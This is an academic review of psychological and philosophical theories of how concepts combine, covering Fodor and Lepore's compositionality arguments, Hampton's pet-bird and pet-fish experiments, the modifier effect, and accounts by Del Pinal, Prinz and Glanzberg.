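Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore have a different reason for keeping such knowledge out, which concerns what a concept can be. In *Why Meaning (Probably) Isn't Conceptual Role*, they discuss the theory that a word's meaning is its inferential role, the set of inferences that people are disposed to draw with it. They imagine someone who thinks that brown cows are dangerous. This person infers "animal", "not green" and "dangerous" from "brown cow". "Animal" comes from "cow" and "not green" comes from "brown", but "dangerous" comes from what the person believes about brown cows, not from either word.

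They conclude that meanings can't be inferential roles, because the meaning of "brown cow" depends only on its parts and grammar, while its inferential role also depends on beliefs like this one.

Replacing all-or-nothing inferences with probabilities only brings back the problem of the green fish, as some made-up numbers show. Imagine a world with 10,000 cows and 10,000 brown things, in which only 10 things are both. If 9 of the 10 brown cows are dangerous and nothing else is, then:

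P(dangerous | cow) = 9/10,000  
P(dangerous | brown) = 9/10,000  
P(dangerous | brown cow) = 9/10

Suppose instead that all the brown cows are harmless, while 9 non-brown cows and 9 brown things that aren't cows are dangerous. The probability of being dangerous is still 9 in 10,000 for cows and for brown things, but it is now zero for brown cows. A formula that uses only the probabilities for cows and for brown things can't give both 9/10 and 0 for brown cows, because those two probabilities are the same in both cases.

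The argument also applies to prototypes. If everyone thought brown cows were dangerous, "dangerous" would be part of the prototype of a brown cow, but not of a cow or of a brown thing. Fodor and Lepore (1996), in *The red Herring and the pet fish*, argue that prototypes fail to be compositional even in trivial cases, though some others had hoped they failed only in exotic ones. Since concepts must be compositional to explain productivity, they say, it is "as near to certain as anything in cognitive science ever gets" that concepts don't have a statistical structure.

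A theory can get around the principle by putting the information about danger into the meanings of the individual words. The entry for "cow" could include "a kind of animal of which the brown ones are dangerous", and "brown cow" would then inherit the danger by an ordinary rule of combination. The entry for "bird" could include "lives in a cage if it is a pet". Such a theory would technically obey the No Peeking Principle, but only because someone had already looked at the pet birds and written what they found into the entry. So the principle rules out very little unless there is also a limit on what a concept such as "bird" can contain.

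Fodor and Lepore see the same problem for inferential theories, which have to include "animal" in the meaning of "cow" but leave out "the brown ones are dangerous". Justifying this takes a principled distinction between what is true by meaning and what people merely believe, and Quine argued that there isn't one. Fodor and Lepore therefore think a theorist can't accept all three claims, that meaning is compositional, that meanings are inferential roles, and that Quine was right. They doubt that making the distinction a matter of degree would help, because compositionality would then be a matter of degree too, and knowing English would only let people "sort of understand" new sentences.

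McCullagh argues that an inferential theory can account for Fodor and Lepore's examples and meet their demand for compositionality if it adopts Robert Brandom's account of inferential roles, which is based on substituting one expression for another. Hampton objects to the demand itself, and thinks prototypes could combine systematically without meeting it. The brown cow example shows that prototypes aren't strictly compositional. That would rule out prototypes as concepts only if concepts must be strictly compositional, and the case for that requirement rests on productivity and systematicity, which may have other explanations.

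### Concepts without parts

Fodor's own solution, informational atomism, holds that the concepts behind most single words have no internal structure, so beliefs cannot be part of them. Stainton and Viger (2000), in *Review of Concepts*, report the principle that having one concept never requires having any other. On this principle, a mind could in theory have the concept of a dog without the concept of an animal.

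Something else must then make the concept DOG about dogs, and Fodor's answer is a lawlike connection between the mind and dogs themselves. (Writers in this field put the names of concepts in capitals.) The parts of BROWN COW contribute only that whatever it applies to is brown and is a cow. A person may also believe that brown cows are dangerous, but that belief is not part of the concept, however firmly they hold it. On this theory, the belief that pet birds live in cages doesn't threaten compositionality, because living in a cage is not part of PET BIRD.

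In *Concepts and Prototypes*, Hampton (2000) considers two of Fodor's arguments for this theory. The first is that concepts don't seem to have the parts that definitions would give them. If "kill" meant "cause to die", it ought to be more complex psychologically than "die", but no studies show that it is. The second is that many complex concepts have no prototype. For example, things that are not dogs have little in common, so nobody could recognise them by their similarity to a typical non-dog.

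Hampton replies that people can judge how different something is from a typical dog. This would explain why a tractor is a better example of "not a dog" than a cat is, and why a wolf might be a borderline case. He also notes that people immediately understand new words such as "prunable" and "replowable", which suggests that at least some words have meaningful parts. Atomism seems to explain little about phrases like "pet theory", since nobody would accept that a pet theory is both a pet and a theory.

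Hampton's most damaging objection concerns how people acquire these concepts. In his paraphrase, Fodor holds that a concept such as DOORKNOB refers to the property that minds like ours "lock to" when they meet typical doorknobs. To do this, a mind must already recognize certain objects as typical doorknobs, which seems to require a prototype. Hampton asks why people would have evolved a second system of unstructured concepts when prototypes already perform all the interesting functions.

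He also compares Fodor to a chemist who insists that oxygen contributes nothing to water except the property of containing oxygen. Real chemists can do better, because they can predict the properties of compounds from the internal structure of atoms. The comparison gives good reason to expect the structure of "pet" and "fish" to explain a lot about "pet fish". It works less well for the cage, because a complete account of what people think about pets and about birds could still omit it.

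### Rips's two representations

Rips thought that understanding a new phrase and deciding which objects it applies to should have a lot in common, and he wanted a single account of both. His best candidate was the "theory theory", which holds that a concept is something like a small theory. A person's theory of birds, for example, might connect wings with flying, and flying with escaping from predators and reaching a nest in a tree.

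Rips himself pointed out that this richer kind of concept doesn't make combination any easier. Hampton explains that it is less obvious how to write general rules for combining theories than for combining lists of properties, and that each phrase seems to need its own rules and more background knowledge. Rips adds that the approach has trouble when people's theories are thin. Someone who knows only that a dahlia is a kind of flower has hardly any theory of dahlias to modify, but would still understand "upside-down dahlia".

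He therefore proposed that people have two kinds of representation for each category. A representation-of the category is a fixed expression in Mentalese, the language that Fodor and others think the mind works in. A representation-about the category is the person's mini-theory of it. When people understand a phrase, they use both kinds in parallel to combine information. For "upside-down daisy", a person might join the fixed symbols into a longer expression while using beliefs about daisies to work out that the petals would point at the ground.

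The proposal provides the stable parts that Fodor and Lepore want while keeping the mini-theories. A person who learned that brown cows are dangerous would revise the representation-about brown cows, but the fixed expression would not change.

Medin and Rips describe a problem that can arise when no part of a word's meaning is fixed. In the 1960s, Ross Quillian proposed that memory is a network in which each concept is a point connected to others, and some psychologists took a word's meaning to be its position in the network. Storing an incidental fact, such as that Fred put a daisy in a lunchbox, adds connections to the network. These change the positions, and therefore the meanings, of "daisy" and every other word. But this fact seems unlikely to change what anyone means by "daisy".

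Hampton's question about Fodor's concepts also applies to Rips's fixed symbols, since the mini-theories again seem to explain most of what is interesting. Rips can give a better answer, which is that the symbols let a person keep thinking about dahlias when their theory of dahlias is nearly empty or completely wrong. But the symbols can't do this unless something makes them stand for dahlias.

Rips concedes that beliefs and symbols may not be enough for that. Gabora and Aerts quote him as saying that part of the story about meaning will probably have to include "external causal connections that run through the referents and their representations". This is consistent with the No Peeking Principle, because a chain of causes leading back to real daisies might explain why a symbol stands for daisies and not tulips without giving anyone information about what upside-down daisies look like. But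 a complete theory of meaning may then have to describe more than what goes on inside a person's head.

### A rule for theorists or a claim about minds?

The No Peeking Principle makes more sense as a rule for theorists who want to explain specifically how concepts combine. It would be false as a claim about how people think, because people use their memories of pet birds to say what pet birds are like. Rips's reply to Murphy assumes that they do the same with boiled eggs.

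The arguments for the No Peeking Principle support different conclusions. One is that a theory of pure peeking would fit any answer. This is a point about good method, and it would hold even if people peeked at every opportunity. The cases of upside-down daisies and trout flashlights show that people must have some way to combine concepts without remembered examples. A theory without peeking therefore has something real to describe, but these cases don't show that people use the same process for pet birds.

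Fodor and Lepore's argument concerns what counts as part of a concept. Someone could think of danger every time they heard "brown cow", and on Fodor's view, the idea that brown cows are dangerous would still be only a belief, not part of the concept. So an experiment showing that people bring such knowledge to mind quickly, or always, wouldn't refute him. Psychologists also can't use the argument to determine which information people use to understand a phrase.

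### Is it fair to excuse what a theory can't predict?

Hampton concludes that failing to predict facts learned by peeking is no criticism of "any theory". This is reasonable for theories of combination, since nobody blames a theory of arithmetic for not predicting how many sheep are in a field. But "any theory" is too broad. A theory meant to describe everything people understand by "pet bird" would be worse if it couldn't explain why people think pet birds live in cages, which Hampton says the exemplar view can do.

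The excuse could also protect a theory of combination from evidence that counts against it. Smith and colleagues defended the selective modification model by suggesting that people remember wooden spoons as large, and Hampton agrees that Medin and Shoben's finding would be impossible to explain without experience of spoons. However, people could give the same typicality ratings by reasoning that wood is too thick for a good teaspoon but fine for stirring a pot. If they reason like this, they aren't peeking, and the model's prediction is wrong.

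Researchers could separate the two explanations by asking about spoons made of a material nobody has seen used for spoons. If people still expected the size to change with the material, they couldn't be remembering it. Hampton accepts a version of this test when he allows novel combinations such as the beach bicycle. Without such a test, a theorist could blame any failed prediction on peeking, and no result would count against the theory.

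## How does knowledge of real things enter combined concepts?

The most detailed evidence on where a combined concept gets its properties comes from an experiment Hampton published in 1987. He used six pairs of categories, including sports and games, tools and weapons, and pets and birds.

He first divided people into four groups for each pair. For sports and games, one group described sports, another described games, and the other two described "sports that are also games" and "games that are also sports". He asked them to imagine explaining the category to someone unfamiliar with it, and to write on ten blank lines any properties that help decide whether something belongs to it. He kept every property that at least 3 of the 10 people in a group had listed, which left about 30 for each pair.

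New people, again in four groups, then each rated the whole list for a single category or combination. They could rate a property as necessary, give it one of three grades of importance, or mark it as not usually true or as impossible, meaning false of every possible example. Because someone who rated properties for pet birds had not rated them for birds, they had no earlier answers to be consistent with.

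Hampton found that a weighted average of a property's importance for the two parts predicted its importance for the combination well. The correlation between the predicted and actual ratings (the multiple R) averaged about 0.8, where 1 would be perfect. The reliability of the ratings was only 0.85, so no other method could have done much better. But a correlation across 30 properties can be high even when the prediction is badly wrong about one or two, as it was for living in a cage.

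### Which properties carry over

Pets are typically furry and live with people, while fish are typically scaly and live in the wild, so a pet fish can't have all the typical properties of both. Hampton's composite prototype model has rules for choosing between them:

1. Pool the properties of both concepts.
2. Treat any property that is necessary for either concept as necessary for the combination. If fish must have gills, so must pet fish.
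3. Give every other property an importance that reflects its importance for both concepts, such as the average, and drop it if the result is too low. Being lovable is fairly important for pets but irrelevant to fish, so people may leave it out of their concept of a pet fish.
4. Look for properties that conflict, and remove some until the rest are consistent.

When two properties conflict, people always keep a necessary property over one that isn't necessary. Pets typically breathe air, but fish have to live underwater, so people conclude that a pet fish can't breathe air. If both properties are necessary, people conclude that nothing could belong to both categories. A fish that is also a bird, for example, would need both gills and lungs. People can still give up a requirement when the context encourages it, which is how they make sense of "stone lion". If neither property is necessary, the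 choice depends on which is more important, which fits better with the rest of the combined concept, and the context.

Hampton's illustration shows how these rules could make a guppy a better example of a pet fish than of a pet or a fish:

| | Pet | Fish | Pet fish | Guppy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habitat | home | sea, lake or river | home | home |
| Do people eat it? | no | often | no | no |
| Breathes with | lungs | gills | gills | gills |
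| Limbs | four legs | fins | fins | fins |

The guppy matches two of the four properties of pets, two of the four properties of fish, and all four properties of pet fish.

The 1987 ratings support the rules. When people considered a property necessary for one of the parts, they almost always considered it necessary for the combination too, and the same was true of impossible properties. To test the effect of conflict, Hampton had people rate how well the distinctive properties of birds fitted with being a pet, and how well those of pets fitted with being a bird. Singing fits well with being a pet, for example, but migrating doesn't. These ratings improved his predictions for pet birds even after he accounted for how important each property was for pets and for birds.

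People already use world knowledge at this stage, before any new property has appeared. "Doesn't leave for Africa in October" is presumably not on anyone's list of the properties of pets, so people have to work out that migrating would be a problem. Hampton thinks they detect conflicts using broader beliefs, such as a rough physics of flight that makes a 20-kilogram bird unlikely to fly. He acknowledges that the model doesn't explain how people store or find information about which properties are incompatible.

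One exception to the rules was talking, which people judged impossible for birds but not for pet birds. The rule is logically correct here, since a pet bird that talks is also a bird that talks. Pooling or averaging the properties of pets and birds couldn't produce this result. Most likely, people thought of robins and sparrows when they read "birds" and of parrots when they read "pet birds".

### Remembering actual pet birds

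Hampton calls this process extensional feedback. Once the phrase "pet bird" has picked out a class of creatures, a person remembers some of them, such as a neighbour's budgerigar or a parrot in a pirate film, and adds what they know about those birds to their concept of a pet bird. In psychologists' terms, the intension of the phrase picks out its extension, and familiar members of the extension then add to the intension. In a formal theory of meaning, the extension adds nothing to the intension.

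Hampton describes talking as an accidental fact about the bird species people have domesticated, such as parrots and mynah birds. Nobody could predict it from knowing about pets and birds in general.

Talking is nevertheless not among the 11 properties that passed the more lenient of his two tests for emergence. A property passed if its importance was below the midpoint of the scale for both parts and above it for the combination in at least one word order. Canaries don't talk, so people may have considered talking possible for pet birds but not important.

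The stricter test required a property to be important in both word orders. Only three passed: being small and living in a cage, for pet birds, and having spectators, for sports that are also games. That is about 8% of the properties that could have emerged, because only 37 of the 174 weren't already important for at least one of the parts. The method probably also missed some emergent properties. Hampton had asked for properties that help to decide what belongs to a category, so people had no reason to mention that pet birds scatter seed on the carpet.

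Most of the 11 properties seem to come from familiar examples. Tools that are also weapons, for instance, are sharp and have a blade and a point, which suggests that people were thinking of knives. Emergent properties were also more common when the two categories overlapped very little. Pets and birds overlap little, for example, so pet birds can be quite unlike typical pets or typical birds.

Hampton later tried to rule out extensional feedback by using phrases such as "vehicles which are not machines". He had people estimate what percentage of each category had a certain property. If no vehicles are natural, then no vehicles which are not machines are natural either, whichever ones a person remembers. But the median estimate was that 0% of vehicles and 35% of vehicles which are not machines are natural. People were presumably thinking of horses, which they often accept as vehicles that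 are not machines but don't often accept as vehicles. Such cases were rare. Of the 51 properties estimated at 0% for the main category, only 6 rose to 10% or more. Still, they show that a phrase can remind people of things they don't already count as vehicles, and people may stretch the category to include those things.

Thagard's theory allows for such information. His pure rules select only from properties already in the two concepts, so they could add gills to "pet fish" but not talking to "pet bird". His data-driven rules allow information about actual cases into the new concept. What they add to "pet bird" would depend on which cases a person had come across, so someone who had only ever met canaries would have no reason to add talking.

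### Metal spoons and wooden spoons

Extensional feedback could also explain the typicality ratings that Medin and Shoben collected for spoons. They tested 25 students on 20 nouns, each with two pairs of opposite adjectives. These are the average ratings from the 13 students who judged metal and wooden spoons, with higher numbers meaning more typical:

| | as a "spoon" | as a "small spoon" | as a "large spoon" |
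|---|---|---|---|
| metal spoon | 7.54 | 7.14 | 4.69 |
| wooden spoon | 4.77 | 2.54 | 8.23 |

In the selective modification model, "large" changes only the size of the prototype. Metal spoons are more typical spoons than wooden ones, so the model predicts that they are also more typical large spoons. But wooden spoons were rated as more typical large spoons, and the same kind of prediction failed for 19 of the 20 nouns. Medin and Shoben chose adjectives that they expected to go together, such as "busy" and "paved" for streets, so their result shows that the model can fail badly, but not how often it would fail with adjectives picked at random.

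A person could get these answers by remembering some spoons, ignoring any that aren't wooden, and noticing that most of the rest are large. Medin and Shoben think that people must usually work out such connections when they need them, because there are too many to store. The size of a bird, for example, is related to its colour, its feet, whether it sings and even the colour of its eggs. General rules wouldn't be enough either, since larger animals often live longer but larger dogs die younger.

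But Medin and Shoben doubt that remembered examples can explain everything. People count a blackboard as school furniture but not as furniture, so they can't have found it by searching the furniture they remember for things in schools. Causes also seem to matter. In another experiment, 73% of the students who compared hair colours chose white and grey as the most similar pair, while 57% of those who compared clouds chose grey and black. Medin and Shoben think this is because grey and white hair both come with age, while grey and black clouds both come with storms. They propose that people use both remembered examples and causal knowledge.

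### Working out what something must be like

A person who has never seen a beach bicycle can't rely on experience of one to know that it has wide tyres. Hampton treats reasoning from general knowledge as a second source of such emergent properties. This reasoning often starts from a problem. For example, a pet skunk could stink out the house, so a person who hears of one for the first time may suppose that a vet has operated on it to prevent this.

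People often reason like this about other people. Kunda, Miller and Clare (1990), in *Combining Social Concepts*, ran four studies of combinations that don't seem to go together, such as a Harvard-educated carpenter. Some people explained the carpenter as a college drop-out or someone disillusioned with business, and others imagined someone who wanted to make very fine furniture. Dropping out isn't a typical property of Harvard graduates or of carpenters, but it explains how one person could be both. The ratings for the two parts didn't fully predict the ratings for the combination. People also seemed to use causal reasoning most when a combination surprised them, so surprise may prompt it. Groom et al. add that people may see a Harvard-educated carpenter as quite unlike both Harvard graduates and carpenters, even though logically the person is both.

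Hampton describes another study from 1990, in which Hastie, Schroeder and Weber had people rate social categories on 15 scales, such as ambitious to unambitious. They counted a rating for a combination as emergent if it was at least one step outside the range between the ratings for its two parts. This was true of 33% of the ratings for ill-matched combinations, such as a Republican social worker, and 23% for well-matched ones, such as a feminist social worker. Well-matched combinations contain no apparent contradiction, so only the extra 10 percentage points for ill-matched ones suggest that people were trying to resolve one.

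Hampton and his colleagues also combined ill-matched stereotypes, such as a socialist and a stockbroker. Of the 63 properties that people considered false of both parts, 22 (35%) emerged in the combination, compared with 8% for the objects and activities in the 1987 study. Some of the 22, such as "unconventional", only describe how odd the combination is. Others are attempts to explain it, and the "knowledge" that people add to a concept in this way can evidently include prejudice. People who took the viewpoint of an Oxford graduate supposed that an Oxford graduate working in a factory was lazy or had perhaps had a mental breakdown, while those who took a factory worker's viewpoint put it down to failure.

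However, a contradiction doesn't always produce something new. The psychologist Sarah Hampson found no emergent behaviours when people combined personality traits, even ones as incompatible as "thorough" and "haphazard".

Hampton asked 19 people to describe impossible objects, such as a fruit that is also a kind of furniture, so that they would reason with as little help from memory as possible. They realised that fruit rots while furniture should last, and they found different ways around this. Some would replace the furniture every week, some imagined fruit that hardly decays, and others kept the fruit alive on its vine in the living room. By Hampton's rough count, people gave about 220 properties that were mainly true of one of the original concepts and 170 that were mainly true of the combination. Memory still helped, because people often started from a particular fruit they knew and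 imagined an orange as an easy chair or a banana as a bench.

### Where does the cage come from?

Extensional feedback requires some acquaintance with members of the combined category, though a film or a friend's story might be enough. Reasoning requires only beliefs about the parts of the combination and how the world works, so people can reason about things that don't exist. So it is fairly clear that talking comes from memory and that wide tyres usually come from reasoning.

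The idea that pet birds live in cages could come from experience or from reasoning. Most people have seen a caged bird, but Hampton points out that someone who hadn't could still come up with a cage by thinking about how to keep an animal that flies long distances, is hard to catch, can feed itself and doesn't want human company. They might also suppose that owners clip their birds' wings.

As that alternative illustrates, reasoning often reveals a problem with several solutions, so people who can only reason should often disagree. People did disagree about the impossible objects. One person thought that a book that was also a lampshade would catch fire, while another made it fire-resistant. By contrast, enough people agreed about the cage for it to pass Hampton's strict test, which suggests that many of them were remembering cages. But they might also have agreed because a cage is the obvious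 solution.

A more direct method is to ask people to think aloud. When Hastie and colleagues did this, some people recalled someone they knew, some applied a general rule about life, and others imagined how a person would react to the situation. So people can use memory and reasoning for the same task. Thinking aloud is less useful for familiar phrases, because someone who immediately says that pet birds live in cages may not know how they got the answer.

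Researchers can study how people combine concepts by measuring how easily they verify a property, rather than by asking them. Springer and Murphy (1992), in *Feature Availability in Conceptual Combination*, tested statements such as "peeled apples are round" and "peeled apples are white". Apples are round with or without their peel, but they are white only when peeled. People verified "white" more easily than "round", even when the words appeared extremely briefly. If they analysed each word before combining them, "round" should have been easier.

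This is good evidence against a model in which people finish analysing the parts first, but it doesn't show whether "white" came from memory or reasoning. People could remember peeled apples they have seen, or work out the colour from knowing that peeling removes the coloured skin. Memory alone wouldn't explain why "white" was easier, because a remembered peeled apple is also round. A better explanation may be that "peeled" draws attention to what peeling changes, which includes the colour but not the shape. Glucksberg and Estes (2000), in *Feature accessibility in conceptual combination*, studied how context can make a property relevant in this way. If relevance speeds people up, response times alone can't show whether they used memory or reasoning.

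Comparing familiar phrases with novel ones is more informative, although even people who have never come across a beach bicycle may be remembering the tyres of a beach buggy. But finding that people reason about novel phrases doesn't show that they stop reasoning once a phrase becomes familiar. People also produced emergent properties much more often for impossible objects than for ordinary combinations, but that doesn't show it either, because Hampton had specifically asked how the impossible objects would differ from typical ones.

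Medin and Shoben suggest another possible sign of reasoning. Students rated brown grass as fairly typical of short grass (6.61) but short grass as less typical of brown grass (3.83). The difference might reflect causal reasoning, since whatever turns grass brown probably also keeps it short, while keeping grass short doesn't usually turn it brown. But memories of lawns could produce the same ratings if most brown lawns were short and most short lawns were green.

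Lewis and Lawry (2016) developed a mathematical model that reproduces the inheritance of necessary and impossible properties and, to some extent, the loss and emergence of others. But people could give the cage the same importance whether they remembered it or worked it out, so a model could predict their ratings perfectly without showing which they had done.

Researchers could separate memory from reasoning more cleanly by inventing a small flying pet. They would tell one group of people that its owners all keep it in the bath, and tell a second group only what the animal is like. If people in the first group later said that these pets live in baths, they would be remembering, and if people in the second group said cages, they would probably be reasoning, perhaps with some help from memories of pet birds. These results would show that people can use either source for a new concept, but not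 which one they use for pet birds. Most adults have seen birds in cages and also understand what the cages are for, which probably makes it easier to remember where the birds live.

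## Can a theory of meaning admit world knowledge and still explain anything?

Whether people remember or infer that pet birds live in cages, they use information that isn't part of the meaning of "pet" or "bird". Some theorists weaken compositionality to allow this. Others keep compositionality but let context select from what people associate with each word, and still others keep most of what people know out of the grammar. Gabora and Aerts go furthest and make context part of what a concept is. All four approaches can accommodate the belief that pet birds live in cages, but it is harder to say whether any of them would be wrong if people believed something else, such as that pet birds sleep in drawers.

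### Adding general knowledge

Hampton and Jönsson propose a weaker version of compositionality for concepts, in which the parts and the way they combine determine the content of the whole "together with general knowledge".

On its own, this principle rules out almost nothing. If people believed that pet birds sleep in drawers, a defender could suppose that they had some general knowledge about birds and drawers. Hampton and Jönsson acknowledge that too much emphasis on general knowledge could make a theory vacuous, because psychologists know so little about how people use it that they cannot derive any predictions. They answer that models built on the principle do make predictions. In the composite prototype model, for instance, people pool and average the properties of two concepts before they use general knowledge to remove inconsistencies or recall examples. Hampton has also indicated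 that compositionality tends to fail when the contents of the two concepts overlap or interact.

The "modifier effect" is a good test of this answer. In 2007 Andrew Connolly, Jerry Fodor and two colleagues asked people to rate, from 1 to 10, how likely it was that sentences such as "Ravens are black" were true. In other versions of each sentence, they added a typical modifier ("feathered"), an atypical one ("jungle") or two atypical ones ("young jungle"). Jönsson and Hampton (2012), in *The modifier effect in within-category induction*, repeated the experiment with 29 students, each of whom saw only one version of each sentence. These are the average ratings across all 40 nouns, with ravens as the example:

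| | Connolly and colleagues | Jönsson and Hampton |
|---|---|---|
| Ravens are black | 8.36 | 8.31 |
| Feathered ravens are black | 7.71 | 7.51 |
| Jungle ravens are black | 6.91 | 6.59 |
| Young jungle ravens are black | 6.48 | 6.27 |

The last two averages in the replication are close enough that the difference could be chance, but the other differences are reliable.

Connolly and colleagues chose modifiers that had no obvious bearing on the property. If "jungle" changes only where the ravens live, jungle ravens should be just as black as other ravens. They concluded that people don't carry over a noun's typical properties by default. They prefer a theory in which concepts combine without changing, and people then use general knowledge to work out what the things are like.

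Jönsson and Hampton found that the sentences people considered more likely without a modifier also tended to be the ones they considered more likely with one. The correlation was 0.41 for one atypical modifier and 0.42 for two. For typical modifiers it was 0.26, which could be chance. These correlations are stronger than they look, because the ratings had a reliability of only about 0.6, so even perfect inheritance would have produced a correlation of around 0.6. But the experiment used just one property for each noun, so it compared the blackness of ravens with the long necks of ostriches and didn't test whether ravens' own properties keep their order of strength when a modifier is added.

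In a second experiment, 40 students saw the plain and modified sentences side by side and either chose the more likely one or said they were equally likely. "Equally likely" was the most common answer, making up 69% of responses for typical modifiers, 62% for atypical ones and 60% for two atypical ones. When students did choose a sentence, they nearly always chose the plain one.

The researchers then asked the students to explain their preferences. Of the reasons for choosing the plain sentence, 45% were about what it makes sense to say. One student pointed out that all penguins are flightless, so there is no point in saying that flightless penguins live in cold climates. Another 19% drew on knowledge, such as that edible catfish have probably lost their whiskers by the time anyone eats them. Only 14% expressed simple uncertainty, for example that Brazil might have black doves, and such uncertainty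 accounted for less than 7% of all the students' decisions. People don't always know why they made a choice, and a ten-point scale can detect smaller doubts than a choice between three answers. Even so, the results suggest that people usually assume a noun's typical properties carry over when the noun is modified.

Connolly and colleagues called it a bad bet to assume that a modified noun keeps the typical properties of the original noun, because each added modifier can take the phrase further from that noun. *On prototypes as defaults* (Jönsson and Hampton, 2007) defends the assumption. Suppose that 95% of strawberries are sweet and you know nothing about Lithuanian ones. Your best estimate for Lithuanian strawberries is still 95%, but you should be less sure of it, because they are a small subset of all strawberries. This would justify both assuming that Lithuanian strawberries are sweet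 and rating "Lithuanian strawberries are sweet" lower than "Strawberries are sweet", though Jönsson and Hampton doubt that people reason this way.

They also describe a result that is harder to justify. Among people who had a preference, "All strawberries have seeds" seemed more likely than "All Lithuanian strawberries have seeds". The first can't be more likely than the second, because Lithuanian strawberries are strawberries. The mistake makes sense if people are judging how similar Lithuanian strawberries are to typical ones. It is harder to explain if people start by taking the overlap of two sets, because the mistake would then have to come from later reasoning.

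Jönsson and Hampton acknowledge that the two-stage theory of Connolly and colleagues is consistent with everything in their two experiments. Neither of the main prototype models, which they favour, explains why atypical modifiers lower the ratings more than typical ones. In the selective modification model, "red" and "blue" add the same weight to the colour of an apple, so they should reduce the relative weight of its roundness equally. In the composite prototype model, Namibian zebras might seem less fast than zebras in general because Namibian things aren't known for speed, but striped things aren't either, so this doesn't explain why "Namibian" would lower the rating more than "striped". Jönsson and Hampton suggest that people are less confident about things that are less similar to the original category or less familiar. Quacking ducks, for example, are ordinary ducks, so people already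 know what they are like.

These experiments could have refuted a model of how prototypes combine, but not the weakened principle itself. If nothing had carried over, a defender could have said that general knowledge had overridden the prototypes every time. So the approach is informative because each model describes what happens before general knowledge comes in, not because of the principle.

### Letting context choose among properties

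In *Prototypes as Compositional Components of Concepts*, Del Pinal argues that prototypes can be part of meaning without any weakening of this kind. He keeps two strict requirements. Every property in a phrase's prototype must come from the prototype of one of its words, and the same rule must apply to every phrase with the same grammatical form. Under the second requirement, an adjective can't change the prototype of "apple" in a way that a similar adjective wouldn't change the prototype of "ball".

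Context has its effect before these rules apply. Del Pinal argues that people store far more information about a word than they use at any one time. Someone worried about the cost of shipping books thinks of them as heavy objects, while someone deciding which books to review thinks of their content. In a 1983 experiment by Emilie Roth and Edward Shoben, people read about a woman who milked "the animal" on a farm. Reading times showed that they more readily took the animal to be a cow or goat than a horse or mule. When the sentence was about riding the animal, the order reversed.

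On this theory, context can only select from what someone has already stored for a word. Del Pinal rejects the view that context can give a word whatever meaning makes most sense. If that view were right, "Mary stopped the apple" could mean that she stopped eating it, which would be the most sensible interpretation in most situations, but the sentence can't mean that.

In "pet fish", the word "pet" picks out the small ornamental fish among all the fish a person knows about, and "fish" picks out decoration rather than companionship as the purpose of the pet. The rules combine these into something like a smallish ornamental fish, and people can add more afterwards from their knowledge of actual pet fish. Del Pinal treats "arctic bicycle" similarly. In a study by Christine Johnson and Frank Keil, people said that such a bicycle would have spiked tyres. Del Pinal's explanation is that the language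 system produces only an ordinary bicycle for use on snow and ice, and slower reasoning adds the spikes. Most participants took several minutes to list properties.

The main attraction of this proposal is its prediction that properties people find by reasoning should take noticeably longer to appear than those the language system supplies. The nearest existing test is a 2006 experiment by McElree, Murphy and Ochoa. People read a phrase such as "water pistols", then a property, and when they heard a tone they had to say immediately whether the property was true of the things described. Information about properties true only of water pistols, such as being harmless, became available about 84 milliseconds later than information about properties true of pistols in general, such as having triggers.

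Del Pinal considers this delay small enough for both kinds of property to come from the language system. Jönsson and Hampton cite the same experiment as evidence that properties of the whole phrase become available significantly later than those of the noun. The length of the delay alone can't show who is right, because McElree and colleagues tested things that most people had already come across. Del Pinal proposes comparing the times for remembered properties with those for properties people have to work out, such as spiked tyres, but he knew of no study that had done so.

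A more basic problem is that "pet" can select small ornamental fish only if a person already associates those fish with pets, and that association looks very much like knowledge about pet fish. Similarly, someone could store caged birds under "bird" and let "pet" select them. The cage would then come from one of the words, as the theory requires, but only because the person had learned about pet birds and stored the information there. The same loophole lets a theorist put "the brown ones are dangerous" into the meaning of "cow".

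Del Pinal also doesn't draw a consistent line between the two stages. He counts remembered properties, such as the whiteness of peeled bananas, as products of the early selection. But he puts the living conditions of pet fish in the later stage, even though he thinks people probably remember those too.

His theory can accommodate the modifier effect. People who read "Baby ducks have webbed feet" infer that this is true because ducks have webbed feet, but they are less confident than they are about ducks in general because baby ducks are an unusual kind of duck. He mentions a later study by Christina Gagné and Thomas Spalding in which a made-up modifier, as in "blika ducks", lowered the ratings even more than a typical modifier did. Nobody knows anything about blika ducks, so the drop can't depend on facts about them. Gagné and Spalding think people believe that a subcategory may lack some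 properties of the larger category. Theories that disagree completely about compositionality can all use this explanation, so the modifier effect is poor evidence for choosing between them.

The philosopher Jesse Prinz also defends the compositionality of prototypes, but he asks less of it. Rice (2013), in *Concept Empiricism, Content, and Compositionality*, describes Prinz's model, which has three stages:

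1. Retrieval: search memory for an existing representation of the whole phrase, or for memories from which to make one.
2. Composition: if the search fails, combine the usual representations of the parts, for example by replacing red with purple to get a purple apple.
3. Analysis: use other knowledge to fill gaps, draw inferences and remove inconsistencies. This is how someone might conclude that apartment dogs are quiet.

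Prinz treats purely compositional thinking as a fall-back for when people have no relevant knowledge. They first peek at what they know and combine the concepts only if they find nothing. Even then, general knowledge can affect how they combine them. In his view, the mind must be able to combine concepts compositionally but doesn't have to do so every time.

This fits the observation that people describe pet birds from memory yet also understand "upside-down daisy". Whether it explains productivity is less clear. People nearly always know something relevant, even about things they have never come across. A person who hears "beach bicycle" for the first time already knows about sand. If the pure fall-back hardly ever operates, it can't be the main explanation of how people understand new phrases.

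Rice raises a different objection, about reference. For Prinz, a concept is a small set of perceptual memories that stands in for a category, and it refers to the things that would reliably trigger it. Rice imagines Alice, who has met only Great Danes. A Chihuahua might not trigger her concept of a dog, so the concept would seem to refer only to some dogs. A theory that includes people's knowledge in their concepts still has to explain how those concepts apply to the right things.

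### Keeping the grammar's meanings thin

In *Lexical Meaning, Concepts, and the Metasemantics of Predicates*, Glanzberg gives concepts exactly that job. Concepts determine what words apply to, and the rules of grammar then work only with the result. His main example is the verb "kill", whose meaning he analyses like this:

[[x ACT] CAUSE [BECOME [y DEAD]]]

In other words, x does something that causes y to become dead. Glanzberg calls ACT, CAUSE and BECOME together the packaging. Many verbs share it, so replacing DEAD with OPEN gives the meaning of the verb "open". DEAD is a pointer to a concept outside the language system.

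BECOME shows why the grammar needs so little from the concept. An event is one of y becoming P if y is not P at the start and is P at the end. Applying this rule requires knowing which things are P at each moment, but not what makes them P. Glanzberg therefore treats P as a variable, like the x in an equation, and the concept of being dead sets its value.

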